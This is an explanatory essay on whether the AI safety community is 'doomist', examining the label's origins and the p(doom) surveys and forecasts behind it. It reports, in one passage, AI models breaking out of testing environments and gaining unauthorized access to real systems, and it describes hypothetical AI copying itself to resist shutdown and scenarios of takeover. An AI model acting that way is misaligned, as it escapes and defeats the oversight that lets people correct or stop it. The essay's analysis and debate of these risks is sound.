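# Is the AI safety community doomist? The charge, the replies and the evidence

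## Who is called doomist, by whom, and what does the word mean?

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, what would cause it and what to do about it. They share the belief that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics call them "doomers", and their outlook "doomerism" or "doomism". The label is mostly hostile, and it has at least four meanings that its users seldom distinguish.

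Much of the early writing on AI risk came from the Rationalists, a community that formed around LessWrong, an online forum about clear reasoning. Their most influential writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that a machine far more capable than people would not share their values unless someone first solved the hard technical problem of giving it those values. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, later supplied much of the money and staff for work on AI risk. According to TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, the movement took shape in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area in the late 2000s. Its members first concentrated on global poverty, but many came to think that protecting future generations mattered most and turned to pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

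The effective altruist and Rationalist movements overlap, and journalists often merge them. Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, though he fits better with the Rationalists.

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made the argument at book length and was widely read. The title refers to AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists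 alive, also signed. They had come to the worry through mainstream AI research rather than LessWrong.

Some of the people whom critics call doomers build the technology they warn about, which makes it less surprising that company leaders signed. Landau-Taylor (2025) recounts in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that a leading Rationalist donor invested early in DeepMind, that Yudkowsky's arguments helped inspire the founders of OpenAI, and that a group left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, citing safety.

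On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, set off the largest public dispute so far when he resigned in a post on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied within minutes that Coxon was correct. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon's complaint was narrower than many of the headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake.

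The timing helped the post spread. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. After Coxon left, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk broadly agreed. President Trump, however, largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026).

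### What they are afraid of

A Wall Street Journal explainer from that week, republished by Hindustan Times as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, sorted the fears of "so-called doomers" mostly into loss of control and human misuse. Both terms need definitions, as does misalignment, which underlies the first.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. The stock example is a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paper clips as possible, turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips. The machine needs no malice to do this, because it follows its instruction literally and the instruction left out everything else its makers cared about.

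Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. For example, engineers might try to shut a system down and find that it has already copied itself to servers they cannot reach. A system can be misaligned without loss of control. If its operators can still switch it off, it is a faulty and possibly dangerous product that they can repair. In the community's worst scenarios, the system has the wrong aims and nobody can change them.

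In misuse, a person has the harmful aim. For example, someone who wants to kill a great many people could have a capable, obedient AI design a new virus. The system may be doing exactly what its user wants, so better obedience would make this danger worse. A community that worried only about misalignment would miss this danger, so the charge of neglecting misuse is serious.

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong and became widely known in 2023. In the reply to Coxon, Hubinger put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not include extinction, and the explainer attached no date to that figure. Most published figures differ this much in definition and time span,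 so comparing them takes care.

### How "doomer" came to be about AI

People used the word in other contexts before applying it to AI safety. By 2008, people on internet forums about the decline of oil were using it for those who expected society to collapse. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the "doomer" as a cartoon man in his twenties who had stopped trying. The climatologist Michael Mann attacked "doomist" writing about climate change, arguing that it leads to inaction. Both the cartoon and the climate dispute tied the word to giving up. So does Merriam-Webster's entry for *doomer*, which includes AI among its examples and defines the term as someone who is extremely pessimistic, "often to the point that they believe nothing can be done".

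It is not clear who first applied the word to AI. Landau-Taylor attributes the coinage to the coalition's "rhetorical opponents" but names none. Effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who hold that people should build AI as fast as possible, are among those who spread it. Know Your Meme traces their name to an exchange on Twitter on May 31, 2022. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* and Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describe them dismissing advocates of caution as "doomers" and "decels" (short for decelerationists). Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told TechTarget that the word works as "a group signifier" that shows the speaker belongs to one camp and assigns the listener to the other.

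The word "doomer" spread beyond that camp. *O.K., Doomer* (Marantz, 2024) was a long New Yorker report on the Berkeley safety scene. By September 2026, a business editor could use the word without explaining it, as Lichtenberg (2026) did in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, about Coxon's resignation.

Most people who are called doomers do not use the word for themselves. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale who spent time in the Bay Area safety scene, told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone in AI safety "call themselves a doomer". That is only one fieldworker's experience, and there are exceptions. Landau-Taylor found that some had adopted the word for lack of a better one. Staff at some Berkeley organisations have also used it without malice for colleagues whose views resemble MIRI's, though this does not show that those colleagues use it for themselves. Many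 of the people called doomers are more likely to describe themselves as advocates for AI safety, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an article for MIT Technology Review based on interviews with 20 people in the field.

Their objections go beyond the insult. Some argue that the label turns a belief about evidence, which people could revise, into an identity they have to defend. Others complain that nobody knows what it means. When one member of the community asked around at a party, people gave several different definitions. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, a page on AISafety.info maintained by volunteers and specialists, objects that "doomer" means a fatalist in other debates, while few people who worry about AI are fatalists about it.

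Landau-Taylor, writing in the political magazine Palladium, offers an explanation for why no other name has replaced it. The coalition first called its subject "AI safety", until people concerned about misinformation and biased algorithms began to use the phrase too. It moved to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which outsiders were unlikely to borrow, but hardly anyone in the coalition adopted it. Landau-Taylor, who thinks the coalition's political strategy is hopeless, apologises for being rude but uses "AI Doomers" throughout.

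This account is partly right, but it is partisan. Outsiders can have "co-opted" the phrase only if it belonged to people worried about extinction, and a researcher who studies faulty medical software could fairly say that "safety" was always the right word for that work. The community also still uses the name, as the interviews for MIT Technology Review show.

Rob Bensinger, who has long worked at MIRI, tried replacing the label "doomer" with a scale, which AISafety.info reproduces. He called people who put p(doom) below 2% "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2% to 20% "AGI-wary", those from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% "AGI-grim". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) These terms are clearer but have not caught on. They also describe only how probable a person thinks catastrophe is, and much of the hostility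 has little to do with probability.

### Who uses it now, and for what

Technology investors and their allies in government use the word to oppose regulation. In 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser and technology investor, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Obsolete quotes both remarks, which concern timing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered that the case for worry "isn't about imminence". It is also hard to see how one weak product could show whether a later, stronger one would be safe.

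Sacks has since used the word for other purposes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he argued on CBS in September that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company while thinking that frontier AI would end humanity, and that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside". That is a fair question to put to Amodei, but it is very different from whether AGI is near. Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). If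 so, he had no stake in raising Anthropic's value, though this does not rule out a political motive.

Later that month, a memo by an outside Trump political adviser circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", put Amodei at the movement's foundation, and accused it of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Amodei denies being an effective altruist. Very little of this attack concerns how likely an AI catastrophe is. The mention of shrimp refers to some effective altruists' work on animal welfare and is meant to make the movement look strange to conservative voters. Effective altruism also has critics outside the right. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that its members'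 beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

Eight months earlier, in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had warned against doomerism. The essay defines it as the belief that doom is inevitable, and more broadly as "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". Amodei is not a doomer by that definition, since the essay argues that people can overcome the risks and that the odds are good. Trump's allies seem to mean anyone prominent who warns of catastrophe and wants rules. That looser usage would cover every signatory of the 2023 statement, including Altman, so readers would learn little about any of them from the label.

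Some scholars of AI ethics, who study harms that AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, argue that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, has observed that the people most worried about extinction tend to be white, male and wealthy, and so are seldom the victims of structural inequality. A 2024 essay in Salon traced the "doomer narrative" to Rationalism and effective altruism and held the doomers disproportionately responsible for the race to build AGI. Landau-Taylor, whose politics are very different, makes the same accusation about the race.

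Sceptical scientists doubt the reasoning, the messaging or both. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington complained to TechTarget that people jump to AI destroying humanity without thinking enough about how it would happen. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown, was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by Coxon's resignation. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats the reply as something close to a threat. Newport also coined "doom trolling" for the frightening way AI leaders talk about their own products, as Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’* explains.

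The suspicion that such warnings serve the companies predates Coxon. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes a string of frightening remarks by Altman. Several are about misuse, including authoritarians with AI, large-scale disinformation and offensive cyberattacks. The article therefore treats some warnings about what people would do with AI as doomer talk, although the most common version of the charge is that doomers neglect that danger.

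### Four senses of "doomist"

Most of these uses come down to one of four claims about a person:

1. The person expects AI to cause a catastrophe.
2. The person thinks that nobody can prevent it.
3. The person attends to rogue AI and little else, and so neglects what people will do with AI.
4. The person believes in the catastrophe from apocalyptic habit and not from evidence.

Bensinger's scale belongs to the first sense, and the dictionary's "nothing can be done" and the first half of Amodei's definition belong to the second. Members of the community most often point to their work on engineered pathogens, viruses or bacteria altered or built to be more harmful, when they answer the charge in the third sense. An essay on Just Tech, a Social Science Research Council site, illustrates the fourth. It interprets talk of an AI apocalypse in terms of millenarian stories, in which a corrupt world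 receives a prophecy and then goes through a time of tribulation.

The second and fourth senses both imply the first, because someone who thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe, or who believes in it from apocalyptic habit, also expects it. The first doesn't imply either of the others, since a person can expect catastrophe on the evidence and still work to prevent it. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to avoid. Hubinger doesn't clearly fit even the first sense. He puts the chance at 10% or somewhat more, which is alarming when the outcome is everybody's death, but a person who gives that figure could still expect humanity to survive, and his job is to improve the odds.

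The third sense is about what people focus on, so a person's p(doom) can't show whether it applies to them. One researcher might put p(doom) at 60%, mostly because of terrorists with engineered viruses. Another might put it at 1%, think that is high enough to justify a career, and spend that career on misaligned AI without considering terrorists. The second researcher fits the third sense far better, despite the lower estimate. Evidence on this charge has to come from what people write about, fund and build.

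The fourth sense concerns how someone came to a belief, and both critics and defenders tend to claim too much about it. Landau-Taylor compares the community with early Christians and with Marxists, whose followers expected the predicted event sooner than their leaders did, but concedes that such patterns "do not directly bear on" whether the prediction is true. People can accept a correct warning for bad reasons, or reason carefully from the evidence they have and still be wrong. To support the charge, a critic would have to examine the arguments and whether believers change their estimates when the evidence changes.

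## How likely do people in AI safety think catastrophe is, and do other experts agree?

Most people who work on AI safety treat catastrophe as a serious possibility, but only a minority seem to think it more likely than not. The best recent evidence comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the existential risk field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

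Whether the attendees are doomist in the first sense depends on how strictly one reads "expects AI to cause a catastrophe". Nobody gave a probability below 5%, so all of them think the danger is real. If the phrase means that catastrophe is more likely than not, at most about a quarter of them qualify. The median attendee is "AGI-alarmed" on Bensinger's scale, near the bottom of that band.

The question also covered disempowerment, so it would be wrong to report the median as a 25% chance that AI kills everyone. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

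Readers of the published results objected to how the attendees were chosen. One commenter called the group "heavily selected for belief alignment" with a cluster of effective altruist organisations, and guessed that the cluster represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The commenter also objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, recommended memos by central figures in the cluster, polled the attendees and then reported the results as what "leaders and key thinkers" believed. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people concerned about it, but replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them.

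Another commenter listed camps that the cluster leaves out, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning and Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of the listed camps had decent representation.

The complaint about memos matters most for the attendees' answers on where effort should go. More guests from MIRI would have raised the median probability estimate, and more academics would probably have lowered it.

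An older survey found a similar spread. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university centres, and 44 replied. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He then asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

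As one respondent complained, a wonderful future would arguably count as a loss under that wording if it could have been far better. The two surveys therefore can't show whether the field has become more or less worried since 2021. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, noted that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions produced notably lower figures.

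Bensinger knew the field well but overestimated how alarmed it was. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his first question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did.

### Estimates by named people

Individual estimates get more press than surveys. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure. Two other estimates come from video interviews with current and former staff of the leading AI companies, which the nonprofit Palisade Research released after Coxon resigned. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the interviews. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) add the conditions behind the highest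 figure. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives Yudkowsky's position.

| Person | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Scott Alexander, Rationalist blogger (in 2023) | AI kills everyone | None given | About 33% |
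| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | AI takeover, with or without extinction | Next ten years | About 35% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None reported | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70%, reportedly |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | None given | Declines to give a percentage |

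Shlegeris and Hubinger estimated the chances of different events, so although Shlegeris's figure is more than three times Hubinger's, he isn't necessarily that much more pessimistic. Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, in expectation, and would have around a 25% chance of leading to human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% chance of a takeover by that 25% gives a chance of extinction of about 9%, which is close to Hubinger's figure, though over a much longer period.

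Time spans also change as people repeat the numbers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article gives "this decade", while the article itself gives the next decade. The confusion probably comes from Coxon's post, which referred to the end of the decade. The error shortens Hubinger's forecast by about six years and makes it much more alarming.

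Some well-known people avoid giving numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Palisade's interviews can't be used to calculate an average for company staff either. Palisade admits that it found participants through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had also published only 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed.

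### AI researchers in general

The longest series of surveys of ordinary AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The general version of the question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 respondents answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

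AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median's rise from 5% to 10% probably overstates the change in opinion. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double the median. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, one of the three versions of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023.

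The typical AI researcher is therefore less worried than the typical Summit attendee, putting the risk at 10% with no deadline, compared with 25% by 2100. But about a quarter of the general researchers gave a figure of at least 25%, so an estimate that high is a minority view among them but not a fringe one.

The researchers disagreed about the best pace for AI development. When AI Impacts asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the present one, 34% a slower one and 29% no change. But 72% wanted more safety research. They also worried more about some human uses of AI than about AI with the wrong aims. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, around 70% said the same of dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% said it of powerful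 AI with badly set goals.

There is little newer evidence from researchers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% ruled it out. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad. The sample is small and "a major risk" is vague, but the poll was taken after the alarming summer of 2026, while AI Impacts' latest survey was taken well before it.

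### Forecasters and expert panels

Machine learning researchers are not necessarily good at predicting social catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows that the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert's figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

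In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

Part of the gap between this panel and the Summit attendees may therefore come from different expectations about the technology. The median Summit respondent gave AGI, defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. That is much closer to the rapid scenario than to the slow one, so the panel's 10% is the fairer figure to compare with the attendees' 25%. The two questions still cover different events. The Summit's includes a permanent AI takeover that kills few people, which the panel's leaves out. Only the panel's would count a pandemic that killed a billion people but left civilisation able to recover.

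An earlier tournament by the same institute produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Individual forecasts varied hugely. Excluding participants who answered zero, the 5th percentile was below one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

Some expert estimates sound far more frightening because they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. IDM focuses on a panel of 272 experts that researchers at MIT convened in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100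 billion of damage by 2050, and its superforecasters gave 70%. A person could accept all of these estimates and still have a p(doom) close to zero.

### The 3% survey

Critics of the doomers prefer a survey from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. Between June 20 and July 22, 2024, they invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers to a large online repository since 2020. The final data set has 4,260 responses from 92 countries, and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

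The team asked one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Malicious use, meaning intentional harm by criminals or members of the public, was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and lost jobs at 7.1%. The researchers were fairly positive about AI on other questions. About 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a survey of the British public.

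O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". The figure is good evidence that few AI researchers think about extinction day to day, but it might have been higher with different categories. Alignment and control was a separate category, with 4.0% of the answers, as was human disempowerment, with 1.0%. Adding those two to existential risk brings the share to at most 8.4%. A researcher who most feared a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could also have been counted under malicious use, however many deaths they had in mind. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, grants in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment, and notes that few people who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant.

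The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts, which they describe as an organisation focused on existential risk, undermined its findings by framing its survey as if researchers had privileged knowledge of the future and by leaving no room for other ideas of risk. Grace replied that the London survey was weaker in most respects, including its response rate, which was 4% compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

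The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, and both numbers are correct. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%), keeping only completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent box. Grace's 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so she compared a strict count for the rival survey with a generous one for her own. Counting only people who finished, the response rates are 5.3% for the London survey and 14% for Grace's.

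AI Impacts still has the higher response rate, as expected given that it paid respondents $50 and the London team paid nothing, but its lead has shrunk. In the 2024 round, 2,052 of 19,874 people responded, about 10%, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them, about 8% of the total. Grace also criticised the London team for discarding a fifth of its completed surveys, but AI Impacts later discarded 23% of its own 2024 responses because it had invited some people by mistake.

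A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected this, reasoning that researchers who weren't worried about AI wouldn't have bothered to open the survey. Two facts weigh against this. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. And when AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, their median estimate was also 5%. People in that group are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread alarm. The survey could still be missing researchers who had thought about the subject and dismissed it, and no method tried so far can rule that out.

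### Why 5% and 3% can both be right

The 5% figure from 2023 is the median of researchers' probability estimates, whereas the London figure is a share of people. A hundred researchers could all think there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity, yet 97 of them could worry more about something nearer and more certain, such as fake news before the next election. A survey of their probability estimates would report a median of 5%, while a survey of their greatest worries would report 3% for extinction.

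In AI Impacts' 2024 survey results, far more respondents were seriously concerned about misinformation than about misaligned AI, but the median respondent still put the probability of human extinction or disempowerment at 10%.

A critic might add that a 5% chance of extinction amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, so somebody who really believed in it should put it at the top of any list of concerns. Researchers who don't may not quite believe their own numbers, may think extinction is far off, or may leave it to others to worry about. We can't tell which from the surveys. Assigning a probability to extinction when asked is different from fearing it, so we should be careful with the claim that thousands of scientists are afraid of it.

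### Who ends up in the field

People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to go into AI safety than people who think the idea is silly. A survey of the field would therefore find high estimates even if the arguments for them were weak, so high estimates are little evidence that the arguments are sound. This selection effect can be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard audience selected mainly by their choice to attend an event about existential risk from AI. Before the event began, they answered a version of AI Impacts' question, and their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the mean among AI researchers.

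Selection affects the other side as well, since every group of experts who are well informed about AI had some prior reason to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who thought building AI was reckless would be less likely to spend a career on it. Company researchers are also probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' sample, since the leading companies now publish less in the venues it recruits from.

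Knowledge of the arguments might also explain some of the gap. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about safety concepts were the least concerned. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

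There is only weak evidence for Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers made up about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from a single Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried read more about safety.

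Field's own experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that sceptics are merely uninformed. Each participant read a short text chosen at random, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions hardly changed. Reading a few pages is not the same as knowing the literature, and only 87 people got that far in the survey, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. But if sceptics only lacked information, a good summary by Stuart Russell would probably have shifted them a little more than it did.

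### Are the numbers worth anything?

Many critics object to p(doom) figures of any size. Shendruk complains that the statistic has no data behind it and lends authority to an "otherwise wild claim". An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but there are no records of civilisations that built superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", also told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times reports.

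Several AI researchers made similar complaints about the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from a doomer's perspective and most respondents would not analyze the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The article also noted that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruist funders. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers share the concern, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments.

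The answers vary with the wording of the question. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. Others were asked when all occupations could be automated, which is nearly the same event, and they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Grace also cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given in response to another prompt.

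In the December 2024 data, a quarter of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, takes a sceptical view in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, arguing that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that here "the field can't agree on anything".

Grace defends using the forecasts, without claiming they are reliable, on the grounds that governments can't avoid guessing. She argues that any decision to speed up or regulate a technology rests on some view of how dangerous it is, and that rough guesses from thousands of informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly concedes that there is no objective probability of doom but still treats expert estimates as important for setting priorities. Grace also doubts that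 people who type 5% mean one in a million, since they could easily have typed 0% or 1%. The surveys did refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously.

Some decisions need a more precise estimate of the risk than others. A commenter on Hanania's article argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same drastic effort to reduce it. That seems right for safety research, independent testing and emergency planning, which would all be worth doing at 2%. The argument is less convincing for a worldwide halt to AI development, which would delay new medicines and much else. For that decision, it matters a great deal whether the risk is one in ten or one in ten thousand, and surveys can't establish which, because their answers change so much with how the question is asked.

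A low forecast is also a poor argument against precautions, because the forecaster may have assumed they would be taken. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists thought a catastrophe was unlikely to reach the institute's threshold because smaller disasters would first push governments to adopt protective rules. If governments did nothing because of those forecasts, they would remove one of the reasons the forecasts were low. Williams's 70% applies only to a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, and most published estimates come with no stated assumptions about either.

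## Do AI safety researchers overlook human misuse when they say what they fear?

The charge of neglecting misuse is most persuasive when it comes from critics who doubt that AI will turn on people but take seriously what terrorists, criminals and governments could do with it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of environmental doom, finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. It adds that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". If that is right, people who study the motives of machines are studying the wrong thing.

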